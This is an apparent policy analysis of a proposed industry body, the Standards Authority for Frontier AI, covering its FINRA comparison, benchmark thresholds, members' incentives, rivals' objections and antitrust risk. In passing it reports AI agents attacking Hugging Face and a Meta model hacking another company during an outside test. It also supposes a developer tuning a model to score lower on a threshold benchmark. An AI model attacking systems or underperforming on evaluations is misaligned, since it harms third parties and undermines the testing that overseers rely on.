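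SAFA's role depends partly on CAISI, which already tests frontier models for the US government. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to add more, according to 李. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. The companies had not worked out how to divide the work between SAFA and CAISI or avoid duplicating it. They could leave national security tests, which may draw on classified knowledge, to CAISI and have SAFA focus on other risks, such as deception. That would be close to the role Hassabis gave federal agencies.

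The founders also had not settled who could join, or what would happen to a member whose model did badly in a test or that ignored a rule. The two failures might call for different responses. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Members could agree not to release any model that failed, but such an agreement among rivals could raise antitrust questions.

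李 reports that a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such a body would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. The doubt seems fair while these choices remain open. SAFA would largely repeat the FMF's work if it only wrote guidance, but testing models and publishing the failures would be new.

### How SAFA compares with FINRA

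Hassabis and the White House both used FINRA as their model. As reported, SAFA resembles FINRA mainly in that both are industry bodies that set rules.

| Point of comparison | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July 2026) | SAFA as reported (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | US government initiative, no statute named | Agreement among companies |
| Supervising agency | SEC | Federal oversight, no agency named | None |
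| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities with the public | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of deployment in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Checks before sale | Seldom vets products | Tests frontier models up to 30 days before release | Supports outside tests, own testing undecided |

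The power to expel matters most. A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, because federal law requires it to belong. The threat of expulsion also forces firms that want to stay in business to pay FINRA's fines, even though a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that FINRA could not sue to collect them. An AI developer that left SAFA, by contrast, could keep selling its models. SAFA could write fines into a contract with its members, but a company facing a large one might leave, and a company that expected trouble might never join.

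FINRA can also demand documents and testimony from its members. A private SAFA could get that power by contract, but only over companies that agreed to it. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and penalties, but SAFA would have no equivalent body to overturn a rule that favoured its founders. US courts generally protect FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory decisions. SAFA could not count on the same protection if it publicly failed a model and the developer sued.

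Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry. The SEC's unusual authority helps to explain why the White House considered putting AI under a financial regulator. That authority covers securities firms, so making AI developers join would probably have required an act of Congress as well as an executive order.

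Even with these powers, FINRA has often looked lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Critics of industry self-regulation would expect SAFA to be at least as lenient, since it would have fewer powers and far fewer members, each paying a larger share of its costs.

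FINRA is also an odd template for testing AI models before release. It licenses brokers, inspects firms and punishes misconduct, but it rarely examines an investment before anyone can buy it. It does review some advertising in advance, along with what underwriters charge for selling new shares. Testing before release is closer to what the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

The film-style option at the White House may be a better comparison for a SAFA without legal powers. The film industry's own board rates films before release. No federal law requires studios to submit them, but studios have reason to do so because many cinemas avoid unrated films. SAFA would similarly need cloud providers, large business customers or others to refuse models it hasn't approved. Google, one of SAFA's founders, sells cloud services and could apply such a rule itself, but refusing a rival's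 model would invite complaints that it was protecting its own.

### Who decides what counts as frontier?

SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. Hassabis's essay proposes a standards body with the same power, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats and the government would supervise it. If three developers control the body instead, they decide which of their competitors face the same tests.

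Suppose the founders' models score between 70 and 80 on some benchmark, and a smaller rival's model scores 58. With a threshold of 60, the rival can release its model without waiting for a test. With a threshold of 55, it has to go through the same process as Google with far fewer people to handle it. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. But a high threshold leaves the founders to write the early rules alone, and a rival that later improves has to accept them.

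The choice of benchmark matters as much as the cutoff score. A general reasoning test would select different models than a hacking test would, and a developer whose model scored just above the cutoff might train it to score slightly lower. Hassabis suggested updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter at first. This would keep them relevant but also give whoever controls them frequent chances to move the cutoff.

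According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta met the FMF's entry rule on frontier models, so SAFA's threshold may be higher. Meta may also not want to take part, because Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

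Leaving out open-weight developers would create a larger gap. Kahn reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control. His essay covered open and closed frontier models from any country. SAFA could download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after its release.

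Open-weight developers still have reason to be suspicious. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. An independent majority on SAFA's board would address part of this complaint, as would publishing the benchmarks and the reasons for each threshold. In September, the founders were still discussing how SAFA would be governed.

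### Status in December 2026

The last detailed reports on SAFA date from late September 2026. In October, one aggregator site claimed that SAFA had formally launched with Microsoft and Amazon as supporters, but no known statement from the companies or report from a major news organisation confirms this.

The companies may still be pursuing the plan despite the lack of news. Hassabis worked on his proposal for months before publishing it, and the founders' timetable runs into 2027.

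## Why do developers join?

A developer might join an evaluation coalition to share the cost of difficult tests, to hear about dangers that other companies have found, to influence the law, to reassure customers and investors, or to make its rivals accept the same delays. Company leaders have openly given versions of all five reasons. No company is known to have said it joined to avoid regulation, but critics infer that motive from the companies' interests.

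Cost and information probably explain the least, because a company can get much of both from outside a coalition.

### Sharing the cost of hard tests

Developers can save money by sharing tests instead of each paying experts to write their own. A good virology test, for example, requires paying working virologists to write questions that no textbook answers, but other developers can then run it for little more than the cost of computing. The AI Safety Fund's grant for the Virology Capabilities Test avoided some duplicate spending. Hassabis also gave cost as a reason for industry to fund his proposed standards body.

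Much of the cost of evaluation is harder to share, because skilled people have to probe each new model separately. Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for its evaluators, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is critical of Anthropic. That is about $200 million a year, more than sixty times the 2025 revenue of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF saves its members money on designing tests, but test design is probably a small part of what they spend on safety. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could save them more if it ran tests itself.

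Even the saving on design does not require membership, as xAI's use of the Virology Capabilities Test showed.

### Learning about dangers that others have found

A developer knows most about the failures of its own models, but it may misjudge even those. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that is overconfident about its system may spend too little on reducing the risks. A warning from a rival could correct this mistake before an accident happens.

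Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company should respond to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe ones.

In that case, though, anyone could learn the details without joining a coalition, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and the evaluator METR each published an account. Private sharing is more useful for problems that would help attackers if made public, such as a jailbreak that still works.

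The dates also suggest that developers did not join the FMF mainly for information. All six members had joined before they signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though they may have expected such an agreement when they joined.

### Forestalling or shaping the law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary restraint can prevent a law, using pollution as the example. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes money and effort, so they do it only if the law would be a large enough improvement on what the companies already do. Companies can therefore avoid a strict law by cleaning up just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

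This is not necessarily bad for the public, which gets some protection without having to fight for it. The theory also predicts that companies will restrain themselves more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and his colleagues found this pattern in US data on toxic chemicals, where larger membership in conservation groups was associated with lower releases.

The threat of legislation to AI developers grew in 2026. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent attacks by AI agents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Senator Bernie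 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Funding a standards body would cost developers far less than such a ban.

But the companies publicly ask for regulation. In his September essay, Amodei argued that regulation is the most effective way to slow AI development because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In a second essay on 30 November, he proposed five principles for binding law and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has also called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, according to ETV Bharat.

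A company risks little by asking for a law that nobody expects to pass, so these statements don't settle the matter. The order of events is better evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to build a framework with the government and planned SAFA on their own after that effort stalled. Business Today reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the body could not rely on the US government to lead. At that point, the companies seem to have been creating a substitute for a law that was not coming, rather than trying to prevent one. That could change in 2027 if Congress starts work on a strict bill and SAFA's founders cite SAFA as a reason to weaken it.

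Events in June 2026 also suggest that companies want to shape the law. The White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved early customers one by one. Altman told the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). A company in that position has good reason to want predictable rules, and lawmakers in a hurry might well copy a standard that the industry already uses.

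Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that companies usually want rules, as long as the rules suit them. It notes that US organisations reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators. That figure covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about AI developers.

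Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was stronger than the proposed federal FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Either Anthropic changed its position or the draft was a compromise it was prepared to accept.

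### The temptation to free-ride

If a coalition prevents a costly law, every developer benefits, including those that never joined. This makes it hard to recruit members.

Suppose there are five developers. Joining costs a developer $20 million in fees, staff time and other burdens, and gives it $12 million worth of shared testing. Each member also makes a law one percentage point less likely. The law would cost every developer $400 million, so each point is worth $4 million to each developer.

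If the other four developers join, the fifth gets 16 (four times 4) by staying out. If it joins, it gets 20 from the lower risk of a law and 12 from shared testing but pays 20, which leaves 12, so it stays out.

Joining brings a developer 12 from testing and 4 from its own effect on the law but costs 20, so the developer loses 4 by joining, however many others join. If all five developers reason this way, nobody joins and each gets 0, although each would get 12 if all five joined.

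Now suppose that membership also improves a developer's reputation, a benefit worth 6 that outsiders don't get. If four other developers are members, joining is now worth 18 and staying out is still worth 16.

| Other developers that join | Staying out | Joining | Joining with a reputation gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 18 |

Free-riding is also less tempting in a group so small that it would collapse if anyone left. With three members and no reputation gain, each member gets a payoff of 4. A member that left would get 8 if the other two carried on, but 0 if they gave up. SAFA's three founders may be in this position, since the project seems unlikely to survive without Google or OpenAI.

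In the example, a law is only a cost to the company. A company that wants regulation, as Anthropic says it does, would have a reason not to join if joining made a law less likely.

### Reassuring customers, insurers and investors

The idea of a reputation gain in the example comes from club theory, which Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied to voluntary environmental programmes. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. A club good is something that members can share without using it up but can keep from outsiders. Potoski and Prakash argued that a programme's good name is a club good, because any number of factories can benefit from it at once, but only if they are certified.

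Such a club has to attract members and then stop them from neglecting the rules once they have the benefit. Stricter rules make the club's name more valuable, but they also make membership more demanding. Audits, published results and penalties help prevent neglect. In the example above, suppose a scandal at one careless member halves the reputation gain from 6 to 3. Members are then worse off by 1 than if they had stayed out, so even the careful ones have a reason to leave.

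Voluntary coalitions seem well suited to AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers have to trust without being able to inspect. A hospital choosing between two models might take a developer's membership in a coalition as a sign that someone has checked its model for safety.

The evidence that this happens is thin, and the best of it concerns recruits rather than customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic gains from telling this story, but it is plausible because frontier developers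 compete hard for a small number of researchers.

A safety practice gives people a reason to choose Anthropic over other developers only until those developers adopt it too. A leading company may therefore gain more from its own reputation than from one it shares with competitors, while a company with a weaker record has more to gain from sharing.

Investors are a more recent audience. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the September essay, though he prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news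 report. These warnings suggest that Anthropic didn't expect investors to see caution only as an advantage.

Investors don't seem to insist on membership either. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but it still was not an FMF member in June 2026.

Developers might join a coalition to get cheaper insurance, since an insurer might charge members less if they made fewer claims. No frontier developer is publicly known to have joined for this reason. Askell and colleagues note that the harm from AI could be too large for a company or its insurer to pay for in full. Insurance premiums would then give developers little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

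### Holding rivals to the same delay

Testing takes time, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom. One company spends less on safety so that it can move faster. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut their safety spending too. All of them end up in roughly the same competitive position as before, but with more dangerous products.

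Drug companies also benefit from selling first, yet they have not had the same race. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe products expensive in older industries. They admit that their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. A company that can do just as well by selling second has less reason to hurry.

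They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A company that cheats does not gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A coalition could improve several of these conditions. If outsiders check every member, each company relies less on its rivals' word. If every model goes through the same testing period, a member that follows the rule doesn't fall behind the others. A coalition can do less about the last condition, but the Hugging Face attack probably strengthened it, because one company's failure led lawmakers to criticise AI labs as a group.

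In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement describing the same pressure, saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also thought the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

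Amodei's September essay is the fullest argument for coordination from the head of a frontier developer. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research can catch up, and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His reason for coordinating is that it would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

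His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators like those from Accenture, a step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what its rivals did. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter for coordination because a company has little reason to keep to a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it.

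Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a shared body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On the day the essay came out, Hassabis said he had proposed a standards body because of the same problem Amodei described.

Under US antitrust law, courts may treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow AI development could be treated this way. A court would take a very different view of a deal to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

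By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver from antitrust law, but Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies planning a standards body did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

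A minimum testing period for every member may achieve part of the same result with less legal risk, because members would not be agreeing to slow down research. A court might still object, particularly if the period were longer than testing requires.

Critics see a less generous motive. Il Foglio accuses Amodei of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic adopts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to US bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers quietly profited from. Il Foglio says that in Anthropic's case the same person plays both roles.

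A company can hold both motives, and the same rule would serve both. Anthropic's actions while its rivals are free to move ahead are therefore more informative. In November, Amodei said that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. A company in the lead gives up little by waiting six weeks, and Anthropic had released two new models that same month, but it was willing to wait without a promise that anyone else would.

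### Is joining only public relations?

Membership may be a very cheap way to buy good publicity. The FMF's fees, perhaps half a million dollars a year, are trivial for a company the size of Google. Companies have to do more than pay to get in, but a condition shows that a company is careful only if a careless one would find it harder to meet. Fees and workshops don't show this, since they demand about the same from every member.

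The FMF's requirement to publish safety guidelines is a greater burden, because journalists, customers and courts can compare a company's conduct with what it wrote. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a company can reduce this burden by making its promises vaguer, as xAI did when it dropped the numerical limits from its framework. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard to meet for a company determined to game it.

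Sharing information can also put a member at a disadvantage, because it may have to tell competitors about its own weaknesses. A company can avoid this by keeping quiet about an embarrassing failure, and the public would probably never find out.

Delay could be the most expensive condition of membership, because a company that holds back a finished model for a month loses sales and perhaps its lead. The FMF does not require applicants to have ever delayed a release. A fixed testing period would be harder to fake, because evaluators could report the day they received a model and anyone could compare that with the day it went on sale.

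## Why do some developers stay out?

Some developers have spoken out against a shared safety body, mainly because of the companies that would run it. Meta, Nvidia and, according to press reports, xAI fear that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta adds that delaying US models would help China. Meta and Nvidia also say that each company already has enough reason to be careful on its own.

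These objections, from August and September 2026, mostly concerned a federally backed regulator or a coordinated slowdown. There is no report that Meta, Nvidia or xAI turned down an invitation to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and its founders may not have invited them.

### Power for the leading laboratories

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that people want different things from AI, so neither a single system nor a small group controlling one can serve everyone. He would rather spread powerful AI widely and let people and institutions check one another. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more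 than any of the specific risks others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

The lawyer example works because both sides in a trial get the same tool and a judge decides between them. Biological weapons are a harder case, since an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everyone. Zuckerberg calls for humility here because there are few precedents. He says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, whereas pre-deployment testing is meant to find the danger before there is an example.

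A body that tests models and then allows their sale centralises the decision about when the public gets them, though it does not obviously centralise AI itself. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Long reviews could have that effect if developers kept using a model internally while everyone else waited.

### China and the cost of a month

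Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. He argues that any policy that slows US releases "even by a month" could therefore put American leadership at risk. Hassabis's proposed body would have had up to 30 days with each model, about the same delay Zuckerberg warns about.

He proposes that developers give the government technical staff and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then start patching critical systems before the model was finished. He prefers this to a fixed review timeline for every case.

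An evaluation coalition could shorten its delays in the same way. Testers could do much of their work on a checkpoint, but someone would still have to examine the finished model because the last stages of training can change its behavior.

Another weakness in the argument about China is that a developer can keep training its next model while outsiders test the current one, so delaying a release need not delay the technology. The developer loses a month of sales, which matters a lot to the company but probably less to the country. Zuckerberg himself acknowledges that taking longer over new risks may be safer when US developers are more than a few months ahead.

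Meta has a commercial interest in flexible US rules for open models. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that such rules would give the company an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic and help it compete with Chinese developers.

### Each company's own incentives

On 15 September, three days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg replied in a post on X. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that people will not use agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

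Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument at a Salesforce conference. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he described safety as an engineering problem rather than a legal one and expected market pressure to hold companies accountable. Observator News' *Meta şi Nvidia fac front comun şi resping apelurile de încetinire* reports that he also warned against a "false choice" between fast innovation and safe products.

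Commercial incentives for safety are strongest when unsafe behavior harms the customer. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose users. But a customer who wants to break into a company's network also wants an agent that follows instructions, and the harm falls on the company. Liability fills part of this gap if the victim can trace the harm to the model and the developer can pay for it.

Meta's own record is mixed. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, did so during a test run by the outside evaluator Irregular, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Neither Meta's incentives nor its membership of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) prevented this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar incidents.

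The Muse delay is better evidence for Zuckerberg's position, because it shows that a company can hold back a product without an industry agreement. But the delay is hard to reconcile with his warning about a single month. He could reply that a company can tell when a delay is worthwhile, whereas a fixed rule applies even when it isn't.

### Three accounts of the talks with Trump

The objections reached President Trump in August, while the White House was considering its FINRA-style regulator. Politico (via Mint), the Wall Street Journal (via NDTV Profit) and The Information (via 李) described what happened, citing unnamed sources.

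| | Politico, via Mint | Wall Street Journal, via NDTV Profit | The Information, via 李 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk | Zuckerberg and Huang |
| How | A phone call that Trump placed in the week of 17 August | Separate conversations with Trump | Public opposition |
| What they said | Sources disagree | The body could give more power to the leading laboratories | Both questioned new AI regulation |
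| What happened to the plan | Still under review | The administration stopped developing it | The draft executive order stalled |

Politico's two sources disagree about whether Zuckerberg opposed the body. A senior White House official said he did. A person briefed on the call said he did not ask Trump to drop the plan and only urged him to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. If the second account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to shape the regulator more than to stop it.

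The accounts of the outcome probably differ because Politico published first. They agree that Zuckerberg objected, but the claim about Musk is weaker because only the Journal names him.

The White House wanted the industry to agree first, so a few large companies could block a federal body by disagreeing. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then carried on without the government, so the objectors may have helped to create a body with less outside supervision than the one they opposed. They may still prefer this result, because they can ignore a private body.

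### The entry-barrier argument

The worry about power does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The case can be built from five premises:

1. A body that sets safety thresholds affects when its members' competitors can sell their models, either because the law requires a pass or because customers do.
2. The leading developers will write most of the rules, since they have the specialists and the money.
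3. People tend to write rules that fit what their own company already does.
4. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large developer as for a small one.
5. Nobody outside the body can overturn a rule that favours the leaders.

If all five hold, the rules will gradually come to protect the leading companies, even if everyone involved sincerely wants safer AI.

Each premise has some support. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary from July 2026, argues the first, that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model clears it. For the third, suppose closed-model developers require every member to monitor its users for signs of misuse. They already do this, but a company that publishes its model's weights cannot, because people run the model on their own machines. As for the fourth, a compliance programme costing $5 million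 a year would take 0.025% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million.

Small developers can make this argument more convincingly than Meta can. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so it could easily afford to comply, and its complaint has to rest on who writes the rules. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, so it benefits from having many customers who build quickly. The Canadian developer Cohere is closer to the kind of company the argument describes. Its co-founder Aidan Gomez objected to letting a "small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

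Supporters of a standards body reply that a threshold based on capability would exempt most small companies, and that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested. They add that open membership would give competitors a say in the rules, and that outside directors, who would hold a majority under Hassabis's plan, could vote down a rule that served only the founders.

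These measures would help, but they leave several problems. A growing company would reach the capability threshold just as it became a serious rival, which is when a delay would hurt it most. Even with open membership, Google would have more influence than Cohere because it can send many more specialists to a drafting committee. Somebody has to choose the outside directors, and few people understand frontier models without having ties to a company that builds them. Start-ups would also need a way to appeal thresholds they consider unfair.

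### Refusal is selective

Meta accepts a good deal of outside scrutiny. It belongs to the FMF, and in his September post Zuckerberg called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. Observator News reads this as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, which some accuse of favouring evaluators it has close ties to.

Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that an industry-wide version of this process would be helpful, which seems similar to a coalition. He controls Meta, as his essay acknowledges, so the directors' power depends partly on his willingness to accept their decisions. Outsiders will learn the most about this arrangement if the board blocks a release he wants.

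Musk's position is less clear. He posted "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's essay, which proposed outside evaluators and coordination among companies, yet the Journal reported that he had opposed an industry-funded body. The two views would be compatible if he wanted a slower pace but distrusted the companies that would control the regulator. But it is unclear from his post which parts of the essay he supports, and NDTV Profit notes that, unlike Altman, he had not backed a federal framework.

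Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in September, "We don't need new laws." Two weeks later, Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord, as did Meta and xAI.

A meeting at the White House on 3 December may have brought all three companies closer to an existing coalition. The Accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the FMF, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), which relays a White House statement. Neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member of the FMF in June, and there is no known report of either joining since. If they do take part, they probably objected to a body with power over releases, since the FMF has none.

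### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models have a practical reason to stay out, because tests designed for closed models can be a poor fit for theirs. This applies partly to Meta, which released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that can run on a laptop, on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

Suppose two models can both give dangerous help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. One is closed, and its developer trains it to refuse such requests, filters its answers, and watches for accounts that keep trying. If a user gets around these safeguards, the developer can fix them the same day. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that this model is safe enough to sell.

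Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's safety filter and train it further on examples in which it answers instead of refusing. The developer cannot see this happening or withdraw the copies. An evaluator therefore has to ask what the model could do without any safeguards, and the model may fail a test that a closed model passes with its safeguards in place.

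The stricter result is justified because the danger is greater. It also hurts open-weight developers commercially, because one that fails cannot fix the problem by adding a better filter. It has to remove the capability itself, keep the weights private or stay below the threshold. A body run by companies that mostly sell closed models would be imposing this burden on a competing business model.

Open models have an advantage in testing. Any university, government or competitor can examine the published weights for as long as it likes, rather than in a five-day window set by the developer. Outsiders can also check one another's results on exactly the same model. But they can only start after publication, when a bad result comes too late to stop the release. A developer could solve this without a coalition by giving evaluators the weights a few weeks early.

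Zuckerberg argues that open software has proved more secure because more people look for flaws and everyone can easily upgrade to the latest version. The comparison to AI is fair for the systems that defenders run but weaker for the models themselves, because someone who wants a dangerous older version has no reason to upgrade.

When the industry letter supporting open-weight AI appeared in July, Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the biggest companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Google and OpenAI signed within days, so this potential gain does not seem to have determined their position.

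### Chinese developers

None of the reports on SAFA mentions an invitation to a Chinese developer. Governments have been more willing to include Chinese developers. Britain invited Alibaba and Tencent to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. In May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged.

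In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be more open about safety. Western companies have made similar promises, so the absence of Chinese developers from US-led bodies does not mean that they reject industry commitments.

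Politics is the greater obstacle. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. Few FMF members would want to share private warnings with companies that the US government treats as a security risk. A Chinese developer would have similar doubts about giving an unreleased model to testers in the United States, and the Chinese government might forbid it.

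American executives who disagree about coalitions often hold similar views on China. Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips because they slow foreign laboratories. Amodei's plan leaves talks with authoritarian governments until last. Both approaches leave Chinese companies outside coalitions for now, so Meta can keep arguing that any agreed delay holds back only one side.

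### When competitors may agree on tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats, which is usually lawful, from coordinating on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development, which is much closer to what competitors are forbidden to agree on. Roughly the same distinction would apply to an evaluation coalition, though a court would look at the details of each case.

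| What members agree to do | Likely antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low | They share technical facts and no business plans |
| Write a common biology test and each decide how to respond to the result | Low | They still choose their own products and release dates |
| Give outside evaluators at least 20 working days before a release | Uncertain | The period serves the test but also delays products |
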